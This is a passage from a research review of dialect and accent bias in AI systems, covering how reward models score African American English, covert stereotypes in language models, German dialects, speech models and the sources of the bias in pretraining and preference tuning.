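The human-written pairs have weaknesses too. Their SAE texts were translated from AAE, the reverse of the benchmark. In both sets, more models favoured the dialect the text was originally written in. Translators may lose some of a tweet's tone and rhythm, and a reward model could be reacting to that loss.

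Leaving the question blank adds further uncertainty, because reward models learn to score answers to questions. The three strongest preferences for AAE all came from chatbots tuned by direct preference optimization. Such a chatbot's implied score measures how much tuning changed the probability of a text. When the text is a tweet that doesn't respond to a question, this change may have little to do with how good the tweet would be as an answer.

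### Ten newer reward models

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models from three developers, most of them newer than those in the earlier study. The test used 1,200 programming, mathematics, logic and planning problems from ReDial, a benchmark in which AAE speakers rewrote standard test questions. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE version of the problem and once after the AAE version.

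Dialect affected the average scores of eight of the ten models. Five gave higher scores after the SAE question and three after the AAE question.

The direction also varied with the subject. Across all ten models, SAE questions led to higher scores in programming, with an effect size of 0.25. AAE questions led to slightly higher scores in logic and planning, with effects of about 0.1 or less, and mathematics showed no clear difference. Individual models can have larger gaps than these averages. Yang's published statistics imply an effect of about 0.42, averaged over all four subjects, for one of the ten, a reward model from Skywork.

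Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI had opposite dialect biases. The one built on the original version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored answers higher after SAE questions, while the one built on the version already tuned to follow instructions scored them higher after AAE questions. A reward model's bias can evidently depend on which language model its developers start from.

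These gaps may have little effect on a chatbot. If AAE wording in the question lowers the score of every possible answer equally, preference tuning has the same result. The gap would matter if it were larger for some answers than for others, but Yang scored only the correct answer to each problem. By contrast, the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured means the models ranked some answers differently.

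### Words out of context

Yang also tested whether the reward models give particular words lower scores. The test used *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that language models process. Some appeared only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, and others only in the SAE texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. Each reward model scored every token as an answer to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?"

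The dialect tokens scored higher, with an average effect size of 0.27. All ten models showed this tendency, though the effect was close to zero in one. Yang concludes that a reward model can favour dialect words by themselves and still react differently to a whole text.

The result rules out the simple explanation that reward models penalise AAE because they give its words low scores wherever they appear. But it is weak evidence that they favour the dialect. Many speakers of SAE also say *wanna*, and *Calculate* is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. AAE also differs from SAE largely in grammar, which single words don't show. Habitual *be*, for example, is an ordinary English word, and only its place in a sentence makes it AAE.

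### Why the results differ

The table compares five of the tests. Positive effect sizes again mean that SAE scored higher. The ranges show variation across reward models and are only roughly comparable because the tests used different texts and scoring methods.

| Test | Where the AAE appeared | Source of the AAE | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, benchmark answers | Answer | Rules | 0.44 to 1.03 |
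| Mire and colleagues, answers to AAE questions | Question and answer | Rules | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Mire and colleagues, tweets and speech | Text with no question | People | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Yang, reasoning problems | Question | People | −0.31 to 0.42 |
| Yang, single tokens | One-token answer | People and rules | −0.37 to −0.02 |

The two tests that found large, consistent penalties used answers generated by rules, while the two that used whole texts written by people gave mixed results. This fits the suspicion that the rules exaggerate the penalty, but the tests also differed in other ways. The rule-based tests put African American English (AAE) in answers to questions, whereas one of the tests with human-written texts had no questions and the other never put AAE in the answer.

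The subject matter differed as well. A tweet about somebody's weekend is casual in either dialect, and a reward model may not penalise casual wording there. The same model could score AAE differently in medical advice, where the standard answers in its training data were probably formal.

The age of the models could also matter. Many reward models in the earlier study were built on language models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, while most of Yang's were built on Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Newer reward models may well treat dialect more evenly, but the smaller gaps could equally come from the change of method, since neither study used the other's test.

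The third experiment by Mire and colleagues is the closest to a real rating, because it compares an SAE answer and an AAE answer to the same question. Its weakness is that it uses text generated by rules. The researchers call for pairs written by AAE speakers in the usual format of preference data. Repeating the experiment with such pairs would be the most useful next test.

That test should also include pairs in which the AAE answer is better. None of the published experiments compare a good AAE answer with a poor SAE answer, so they do not show how often a preference for SAE would outweigh a difference in quality. Even a large and consistent preference could decide only close calls, or it could regularly rank a wrong answer first.

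Reward models also usually score each answer separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found more bias when models were given both answers together, so these results may understate the bias of AI judges used that way.

### Other varieties and languages

Few studies have tested reward models on other non-standard varieties. Yang's token test included Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, but the texts were produced by conversion rules and the models scored only isolated tokens. Dialect tokens scored clearly higher for Chicano and Singaporean English, while the average difference for Indian English was close to zero. These results are weak evidence of how the models would score a full answer in any of these varieties.

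*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* studied a related question in Arabic, but tested five pretrained language models rather than reward models. It compared the probabilities the models gave to matching sentences in different varieties, and included deliberately ungrammatical sentences to check whether a model treats a less prestigious Egyptian dialect as simply wrong. A test of reward models could similarly compare an AAE answer with a scrambled one. If the AAE answer scored no higher, the model would be treating the dialect as broken English.

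*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) describes preference data covering 22 Arab countries, which could eventually help test whether reward models score non-standard varieties lower. But the paper focuses on culture and leaves wider coverage of regional dialects to future work.

More researchers have compared languages than dialects, though *mR3* (2025) calls research on multilingual reward models "highly limited". It reports that existing reward models do worse outside English. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), scores derived from an English-tuned model ranked the better answer higher 71 per cent of the time in English, 69 per cent in French and 61 per cent in Spanish. These gaps are of the same order as the drop for African American English (AAE).

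Lower accuracy does not always come with lower scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models on the same professionally translated material in 23 languages. English scored lowest on average, while Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi were among the highest. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher.

The usual accuracy test did not reveal these differences. On safety questions, one Skywork model picked the better answer 93 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian. But with a single pass mark for all languages, 23 per cent of the English answers passed, compared with 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. A company that uses a reward model to filter out harmful answers could let through far more of them in Ukrainian than in English.

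Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answer from each pair, which makes the result harder to interpret because a bad answer should score low. The models may have scored English lowest because they detected faults best in English, not because they favoured the other languages. The researchers suggest that models give higher scores when they are less certain, and they found that languages that were harder for the models to predict did score higher. Within a single language, however, harder-to-predict answers to chat questions tended to score lower, so uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation.

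Unfamiliar wording does not always raise scores, since rule-made AAE scored lower than SAE. One possible reason is that a reward model scores Hindi as a different language but AAE as English with mistakes. Researchers could test this by scoring the same answers in SAE, in AAE written by its speakers, in SAE with random errors and in another language.

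## How do finished models judge people by their dialect?

Language models tend to attribute worse traits to a writer when a message is in African American English (AAE) than when the same message is in Standard American English (SAE). In the best-known experiment, models judged a hypothetical defendant, with a short text as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1 per cent when it was in SAE. Later studies have found bias against German dialects and against some accents in speech. But most of these tests use invented situations, so it is uncertain how much the bias affects real decisions.

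### From voices to probabilities

Reward models score answers, but landlords and employers could use an ordinary language model to judge people by their writing. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched-guise test to see whether dialect affects such judgments. They gave a language model the same message in two dialects, whereas Lambert's listeners had rated the same speaker in two languages.

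The researchers used 2,019 tweets in AAE that people had translated into SAE. One begins *I be so happy when I wake up*, and its translation begins *I am so happy*. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), they put each tweet into a sentence that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says '...' tends to be", and recorded the model's probability for various next words, such as "intelligent".

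Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3 per cent after the AAE tweet and 0.2 per cent after the translation. The score for that pair is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. A positive average score over all the pairs means that the model associates the word more with AAE. The researchers used several wordings of the sentence because small changes to a prompt can shift a model's probabilities unpredictably.

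They also ran the test on AAE and SAE tweets that were not translations of each other. This doesn't control for meaning, but it is more realistic because speakers of different dialects often write about different things. The two versions of the test gave similar results and the paper combines them, so its main figures partly reflect what people tweeted about.

The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with human feedback. The newest version was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results may not describe current models. GPT-4 was harder to test because OpenAI's restrictions often kept the researchers from seeing the probabilities they needed.

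### Covert and overt stereotypes

The trait words came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes. Researchers ran the first study in 1933 and repeated it in 1951, 1969 and 2012. Hofmann and colleagues used the words to test models for *covert* stereotypes, which the dialect alone triggers, and *overt* stereotypes, which they tested by asking about African Americans by name, without using AAE. The table shows the five adjectives that three OpenAI models associated most strongly with African Americans or with AAE. GPT-3, which had not been trained with human feedback, was an extra model for comparison.

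| Model | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all the overt adjectives are positive and all the covert ones are negative. A company that checked GPT-4 only by asking about African Americans would have missed the negative ones.

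Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people, and closest to those recorded in 1933. The first claim compares covert stereotypes with overt ones, because the Princeton studies asked people about a named group. A fairer comparison would be with people's reactions to the same tweets, which could be just as negative.

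The resemblance to 1933 is also less clear in the newer models. It comes from comparing each model's whole ranking of the adjectives, and the top five alone give a more mixed result. Of GPT-4's top five covert adjectives, only "ignorant" was in the human top five of 1933, while "loud" and "aggressive" were both in the top five of 2012. GPT-4 may have absorbed recent stereotypes along with old ones.

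The researchers then tested eight features of AAE separately, including habitual *be*, *ain't* and the omission of *is*. Each one triggered the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others, and texts with more of the features had a larger effect. The bias may therefore be weaker in ordinary conversation, where AAE speakers use these features less often. One of the eight was spelling *-ing* as *-in*, which casual writers of many dialects also do.

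The researchers used other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random noise to test whether models respond negatively to dialects in general, or to any departure from Standard American English. Neither tendency could adequately explain the stereotypes.

### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The same method can measure which jobs a model associates with a speaker. Across 84 occupations, the average score was −0.046, meaning that AAE made the models less likely to associate the speaker with any job. The effect is small. Since the score is a logarithm, a typical job title was about 4.5 per cent less probable after an AAE text than after an SAE one.

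The models associated psychologist, professor and economist least with AAE. Cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest associations, as did singer, musician and comedian, in line with an old stereotype about Black entertainers. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, though the strength of the association explained only 19 per cent of the variation in prestige.

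For the conviction test, Hofmann and colleagues told the models that someone was accused of an unspecified crime and gave a text by the defendant as the only evidence. In a second test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models chose between life in prison and death. They chose death 27.7 per cent of the time after an AAE text and 22.8 per cent after an SAE one, a relative increase of about a fifth. Every model showed this pattern except T5, where one of the smaller versions showed the reverse.

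The conviction rates themselves mean little, because a model that convicts 62 per cent of defendants on the strength of an ordinary tweet is not weighing evidence. Only the gap between the dialects is informative, and even that is hard to interpret. The researchers counted the more probable outcome as the verdict. When "convicted" and "acquitted" are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse the verdict, so a gap of 6.6 percentage points could come from small changes in many close cases.

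### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to study the effect of human feedback. For each model, they took the adjectives it associated most strongly with the group or the dialect, and averaged crowd workers' ratings of how favourable those adjectives are, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |

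The gap between overt and covert stereotypes grew from 0.93 to 2.08, entirely because the overt ones became more positive. The covert ones became slightly less negative, but that change could easily be due to chance.

The paper's statement that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap is therefore accurate, but it doesn't mean that feedback made GPT-3.5 more prejudiced against AAE speakers. The covert stereotypes became somewhat stronger, rising from 0.153 to 0.187 on the study's scale, but this change was not statistically significant either. The test apparently used only nine measurements per model, so it could have missed a moderate change in either direction. GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in other ways, including its training on example answers.

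Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the pattern. Most people recognise an insult to a named racial group, so developers and raters can remove it. Fewer people know that a dialect can trigger prejudice, and developers had no training step to address it.

Model size had a similar effect. Larger models predicted AAE text better and had weaker overt stereotypes, but their covert stereotypes were stronger, so being better at predicting a dialect evidently doesn't guarantee less bias against its speakers.

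### Race or prestige?

AAE differs from SAE in two ways that matter to a prejudiced reader. It is associated with Black speakers, and it has less prestige. A test that compares only these two dialects can't show which difference a model is reacting to.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji designed an experiment to separate them. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at the AIES conference on AI and ethics in October 2026. Abdullah said in an interview (Smith, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, 2026) that the title refers to a biblical story in which soldiers guarding a river crossing identified their enemies by how they pronounced "shibboleth".

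According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can examine, judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The researchers measured how strongly the models associated each writer with words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "unstable". They varied the writer's role to see whether the bias changes as the relationship becomes more personal.

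Nigerian Standard English is a standard variety whose speakers are nearly all Black, so a model that reacts to race should rate it below Standard American English (SAE). Nigerian Pidgin has less prestige than Nigerian Standard English, but many people speak both, so if a model rates Pidgin lower than Nigerian Standard English, race is unlikely to be the reason.

Dalhousie News reports that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. The study produced over half a million scores, but they come from 260 sets of sentences, so there were far fewer independent texts than scores.

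Neither comparison fully isolates its cause. Nigerian Standard English differs from SAE in nationality as well as race, so a model could be reacting to foreignness. Nigerian Pidgin is a creole whose grammar is further from SAE than AAE's is, so low scores for it could reflect poor comprehension as well as prejudice.

### German dialects without the tweets

German dialects offer another way to separate race from prestige, because Germans don't associate them with a racial group. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues tested ten models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. They used 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, among them Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated each article into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

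Each model saw two writers, one using dialect and the other standard German. In the association task, it had to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. Five of the adjectives described a trait, such as being uneducated, and the other five described its opposite. A model scored 1 if it gave all five "uneducated" words to the dialect writer and all five "educated" words to the standard German writer, 0 if it split them evenly, and −1 if it did the reverse.

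The decision task was closer to what a person might ask a chatbot to do. The model first wrote short profiles of the two writers, for example as job seekers at a careers fair. It then recommended which one should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers.

All ten models showed significant bias in both tasks. Llama 3.1 70B associated dialect writers with words for "uneducated" and consistently recommended them for jobs that need less education. Some of the other associations are harder to call prejudices. For example, the study counts associating a dialect with rural life as bias, but dialect speakers are more common in the countryside.

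A dialect's low prestige can evidently be enough for a model to judge people worse. This is consistent with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that AAE stereotypes are more than a general bias against dialects, because a model can associate each group with a different stereotype, such as carelessness for Bavarian writers and aggression for AAE speakers.

The German texts also help answer a common objection to the AAE experiments, which is that tweets are casual and a translator may make them sound calmer or more polite. In the pair quoted earlier, *cus* and *feelin* become *because* and *feel* in the translation, so the register changes along with the grammar. The German texts are encyclopaedia articles, which are formal in both versions, and the models still judged the dialect writers worse. But GPT-4o's translations may read more smoothly than the originals, even after correction, which could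 have helped the writers of standard German.

### Two texts side by side

The German models were always shown both writers at once, which may have increased the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, by Kritee Kondapally and colleagues, tested this with the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, all trained to be helpful and harmless.

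Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits in opposing pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity. It rated each tweet five times, and the most common rating counted. In one condition the model saw each tweet separately, and in the other it saw both versions of a tweet together.

In both conditions, models rated the AAE versions lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher on aggression. The gap was larger when the two versions were side by side. Kondapally and colleagues note that the comparison did not consistently increase the bias in other versions of Llama, an exception the paper's title leaves out.

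This matters for any task in which a model ranks people, such as shortlisting job applicants. But the experiment may exaggerate the problem. When two tweets mean the same thing, they differ only in dialect, and asking for two sets of ratings may prompt the model to give different ones. Real applicants would also differ in experience and in what they wrote. Researchers have not yet shown that the comparison has the same effect when the model can consider more relevant differences like these.

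The experiment reuses the earlier study's tweets, so it is only a partial replication, and any flaw in the translations would affect both results. Kondapally and colleagues add that the tweets came from a collection chosen for being in AAE with 99.9 per cent confidence, and may not represent the variety's full range.

### Naming the race or naming the dialect

In Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, naming African Americans produced more positive stereotypes than showing the models AAE. Both later studies report that naming makes the bias worse and present this as contrary to earlier work. Valentin Hofmann also co-authored the German study.

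The disagreement largely disappears once we look at what each study named.

| Study | What the prompt named | Did the model also see dialect text? | Bias compared with dialect text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | African Americans | No | Weaker |
| Kondapally and colleagues | The dialect | Yes | Stronger |
| Bui and colleagues | The dialect | No | Stronger |

Developers train models to avoid negative statements about racial groups, which probably explains GPT-4's flattering adjectives. They may have done less to prevent negative statements about dialects. Bui and colleagues limit their conclusion to "linguistic demographics", groups defined by how people speak or write.

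A researcher could easily test this explanation by giving one model the same AAE tweet with no label, with the dialect named, with the writer's race stated, and with both. If training has protected racial groups but not dialects, stating the race should reduce the bias and naming the dialect should increase it. The published studies can't settle this because they used different models and tasks.

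Labels have mixed effects on people too. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, they made workers more lenient towards AAE tweets, but people in Britain showed more bias when judging the names of accents than when judging real voices. The German result resembles the British one, since a model given only a label such as "Bavarian" has only the stereotype to judge by.

### When a dialect is merely improbable

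A language model can assign a low probability to a sentence without associating its writer with anything bad. The Arabic study, *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, measured only which sentences models found more probable. The researchers took sentences in Sa'idi, a less prestigious dialect from southern Egypt, and changed them into the prestigious Cairo dialect, usually by altering one feature. They also made ungrammatical versions by replacing the feature with a meaningless form.

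Most of the models ranked the Cairo version as the most probable about 80 per cent of the time and the meaningless version about 2 per cent of the time. One version of Llama ranked the Cairo version first only about half the time. When the Cairo version ranked first, the Sa'idi version was still more probable than the meaningless one in about 90 per cent of cases, so the models were treating Sa'idi as genuine Arabic, but as less probable than the Cairo dialect.

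People write far more in the Cairo dialect online, so a model could learn this preference simply from how common the dialect is. But most of the models preferred the Cairo form even though the rest of each sentence was in Sa'idi. This suggests a stronger effect, because a model that recognised the dialect should have favoured the Sa'idi form. The test did not measure attitudes towards speakers of either dialect, so it isn't evidence of a stereotype.

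### Accents in speech models

Some newer models process recorded speech without first turning it into text, so they can react to an accent even when the words are identical, as Baugh's landlords did. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, November 2026) describes a University of Washington study of Google and OpenAI models used to assess interviews and tests. The models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

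When everyone reads the same script, the objection about tweets no longer applies, because nobody's wording is ruder or more casual. But speakers still differ in how fluently they read and how clear their recordings are. Whether the lower scores are unfair also depends on the task. Pronunciation may be part of what a spoken English test measures, but it should hardly matter in most job interviews.

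Accent bias varies between tasks. *VIBE* (2026) tested speech models on five tasks using real recordings, and measured how much the models' responses differed between groups of speakers. In one collection of recordings, the average difference was 8.25 when the models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The same two tasks were highest and lowest in a second collection, which had different accents and sentences. Ranking the models by bias also gave a similar order in both collections, with a correlation of 0.76.

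A hiring test alone would therefore have understated these models' accent bias. However, the measure shows how much the responses differ without showing which group did worse. Advice can vary with a speaker's accent in harmless ways, such as suggesting different restaurants.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found little difference in how well three speech models answered speakers with six accents. An AI judge picked the best and worst answer in each of 238 groups. It chose the answer to an Eastern European speaker as the worst 52 times and the answer to a Chinese speaker 45 times. If accent made no difference, each accent would get the worst answer about 40 times. No accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

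One of the three models, LFM2-Audio, showed a clearer gap, scoring 0.59 points higher for helpfulness with southern British speakers than with Eastern European ones. When the judge compared answers for respectfulness, 88 per cent of the comparisons were ties. The University of Washington study tested how models judge a speaker, whereas this one assessed the answers the speaker received, so a model could still be polite and helpful to someone it would mark down in an interview.

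### Do associations predict decisions?

Abdullah told Smith that covert bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words rather than in the text it produces, so ordinary tests of its answers will miss it. This is a good reason to measure probabilities, but the main doubt about the method is that a bias does no harm to anyone if it never affects what a model writes.

Some of the newer evidence shows that dialect bias does reach the text models write. The models tested by Kondapally and colleagues rated AAE tweets worse in their written answers, and those in the German study recommended dialect writers for less skilled jobs. An employer could have acted on the models' answers in both experiments.

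But the words a model associates with dialect speakers can be a poor guide to its decisions about them. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. In the association task, the models that Bui and colleagues tested instead associated dialect writers with words for "unfriendly". In the decision task, where one scenario involved a "chatty" and a "distant" colleague, the models followed the human stereotype.

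Real decisions also involve more information than a tweet. A tenant's application includes income and rental history, and most people write applications in a fairly standard style. Dialect is more likely to appear in informal text, such as a message to a letting agent. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some recruiters already use software to analyse applicants' social media posts.

The British study of lawyers varied accent and the strength of a person's case together, but none of these studies did the same with dialect. If models mostly judge on substance, as the lawyers did, a strong applicant would rarely lose the flat because of dialect, but dialect could still decide between two applicants with similar incomes and references.

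## Does the bias come from raters, from pretraining or from AI judges?

Pretraining is the best-supported source of language models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English (AAE). Researchers who tracked these stereotypes through preference tuning found that they were present beforehand and hardly changed. It is less clear why reward models give low scores to AAE answers. Raters probably had little direct influence, because public rating data contain very little AAE. AI judges can favour styles that people don't, but the tests so far haven't compared how AI judges and people rate the same answer in two dialects.

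### What each explanation predicts

If raters are the source, the bias should appear or grow during preference tuning. Two reward models trained on the same ratings should also have much the same bias, even if they started from different language models.

If the bias comes from pretraining, it should already exist in the *base model*, the pretrained model before any further training. Reward models built on different base models could then treat AAE differently even if they were trained on identical ratings.

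If the bias comes from AI judges, they will prefer the Standard American English (SAE) version of an answer, and a model tuned on their ratings will be more biased than one tuned on human ratings.

The bias can have more than one source. An AI judge is a language model, so its bias could come from its own pretraining or from the people who rated its answers. The example answers used in fine-tuning could also add bias. A model may misunderstand African American English (AAE), score it low or associate its speakers with bad traits, and each problem could have a different cause.

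### How little AAE the training text contains

Developers take most pretraining text from the web and discard much of it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public collections for AAE with the same tweet-trained software that Mire and colleagues used. The software classed between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents as AAE. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection that keeps only highly educational pages, the figure was 0.0009 per cent, or nine documents in a million.

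Many of these documents were not really AAE. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of them from C4, a widely used collection. They found recognisable AAE in 45 per cent of the texts with the software's lowest confidence scores, but in only 23 per cent of those with its highest. Many of the texts without recognisable AAE were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The software may also have missed some AAE, so the true share of AAE is uncertain.

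Some of the AAE was imitation. Of the filtered C4 texts with AAE features, the readers thought 51 per cent were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and most of those looked machine-made. In one post, a company told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12 per cent of the documents classed as AAE shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on AAE mainly from songs, adverts and imitations could learn a distorted idea of who writes it. This might help explain why the models in Hofmann and colleagues' study associated AAE with singers and comedians, though the researchers did not trace that association to particular texts.

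Filtering removes much of the web's AAE from pretraining data. Deas and colleagues found that a block list of words meant to catch inappropriate pages removed about 8 per cent of all C4 documents but 37 per cent of those classed as AAE. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality on equal numbers of AAE and SAE web pages, and 13 were more likely to discard the AAE pages. According to *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), Gururangan and colleagues found the same tendency in quality filters in 2022.

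The AAE and SAE pages were not paired texts, so the filters' scores may partly reflect subject or register. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Most filters favoured transcripts of AAE conversation over AAE tweets and lyrics, but few such transcripts exist online. Companies such as OpenAI keep their pretraining data private, and it could contain more AAE or less.

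The scarcity of African American English (AAE) in pretraining data could explain why a model misreads AAE, but not why it associates AAE speakers with laziness. A model would have to learn that association from the remaining text, whether from passages in AAE, the text around them or descriptions of the people who speak it.

### AAE is harder to predict

Yang gave nine base models the same reasoning problems in SAE and in AAE and measured how well the models predicted each token. The measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, in *nats*. A token with a probability of 10 per cent scores 2.3 nats, and a less probable one scores higher.

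The models' average loss was 0.56 nats per token higher on AAE than on SAE, and the gap was between 0.47 and 0.66 in every model. Since exp(0.56) is about 1.75, a typical SAE token was about 1.75 times as probable as a typical AAE one, for example 10 per cent compared with 5.7 per cent.

Part of this gap may come from the choice of problems. The SAE versions are based on well-known test questions that have been online for years, so some of them may have been in the models' training data, whereas the AAE versions are newer. Testing with problems that are new in both dialects would give a fairer estimate.

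Yang also calculated how training on a given text would change each model, and compared the directions of these changes. A similarity of 1 means that two texts would change the model in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. Two different SAE problems had an average similarity of 0.57, but the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem had a similarity of only 0.35. An SAE problem and a copy with about 15 per cent of its characters deleted had a similarity of 0.36.

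Yang concludes that AAE is harder for base models to learn from than unrelated SAE text. But the comparison depends on wording as well as meaning, and the unrelated SAE texts came from the same benchmark and probably shared many stock phrases. Writing SAE in alternating capitals lowered the similarity to 0.29, further than AAE did, so a drop in similarity is not in itself evidence of prejudice. The result does show that a text's form strongly affects the models even when its meaning stays the same.

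Language models often split AAE spellings into more tokens. To test whether this causes the gap in accuracy between SAE and AAE questions, Yang fed the text to tuned versions of the models one character at a time. The gap widened in five of the nine models and narrowed in four, so how the models split words during use is not the main cause.

AI judges and reward models could also give text a low score because it is improbable. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier findings that AI judges favour text that is predictable to a language model. Zhou and colleagues' reward models likewise tended to give lower scores to less predictable chat answers within a single language. A judge or reward model that scores this way would favour SAE even if no rater had voted against AAE. Researchers could test this by comparing AAE answers with SAE answers that are equally hard to predict.

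### What reward models inherit from their base models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model's preferences depend on its base model, though they studied values rather than dialect. They had ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions about the greatest thing ever. Yang later used the same method.

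The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". The effect size was about 0.4 across 54 versions of the question. In earlier work, the same group had found that, of two reward models from one developer trained on the same ratings, the Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma-based one ranked "Love" first. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way before any tuning, in the probabilities they gave these kinds of words.

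Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two base models, with identical ratings and settings. The difference shrank over about the first third of training, then levelled off. They repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, and needed roughly 100,000 to bring the two base models close together. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the original language model, still showed a large difference after more than 630,000.

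These results show that a reward model doesn't simply reflect its raters. The tests used one-word answers, and the reward models the researchers trained were small, so the figure of 100,000 comparisons may not apply to larger models. It may also be too low for dialect, because preference data contain many answers that touch on success and friendship but very few in AAE, so ratings can do less to correct whatever the base model has learned about AAE.

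### When the gap between Englishes appears

Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after each stage of tuning. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word without using certain forbidden words. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each model read the conversation up to the point just before the correct guess and had to name the word.

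The base models were right about 5 to 8 per cent of the time, with a gap of about one percentage point across the three varieties. After tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Most of this gap appeared when developers fine-tuned the models on example answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy two models based on Mistral gained at that stage.

| Model | American | Nigerian | Indian |
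|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Preference tuning changed much less. It gave Mistral SFT a further significant gain in American English but made no significant difference to OpenChat.

The example answers may not have caused the gap. The base models were wrong more than 90 per cent of the time, so their accuracy could not differ much between varieties. Fine-tuning taught the models to answer questions, which may have exposed differences in understanding that already existed. The three groups of players also had different conversations, so some of the gap could come from harder hints. Ryan and colleagues measured the models' comprehension of the players' language, not their judgements of the players.

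They also tested whether a reward model's preferences carry over to the chatbot it helps to train. For 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, the Starling reward model scored each of 181 countries as the answer. Across the roughly 20 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' views. But the chatbot tuned with Starling's scores did not adopt this ranking and instead ranked countries much as its base model did.

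Ryan and colleagues think this happened because opinions about countries seldom came up during preference tuning, so the scores had little chance to affect them. The same could happen with dialect. If the questions used in tuning rarely lead a chatbot to answer in AAE, a low score for AAE will hardly change its behaviour. The result comes from one reward model and one subject, but it is a reason not to assume that chatbots show the full penalties found in reward models.

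### Stereotypes before and after preference tuning

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of what preference tuning does to stereotypes. They used three methods to tune Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, and applied one of them to Mistral as well. They repeated Hofmann and colleagues' tests for covert and overt stereotypes before and after tuning.

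The covert stereotypes kept their overall pattern. Direct preference optimization raised Llama 3's average score for the paired tweets by 0.175, so traits in general became more strongly associated with AAE. But the rise was nearly the same for every trait, good or bad, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. The overt scores changed twice as much on average and far less evenly. Training longer or on two other preference datasets also left the covert pattern mostly unchanged.

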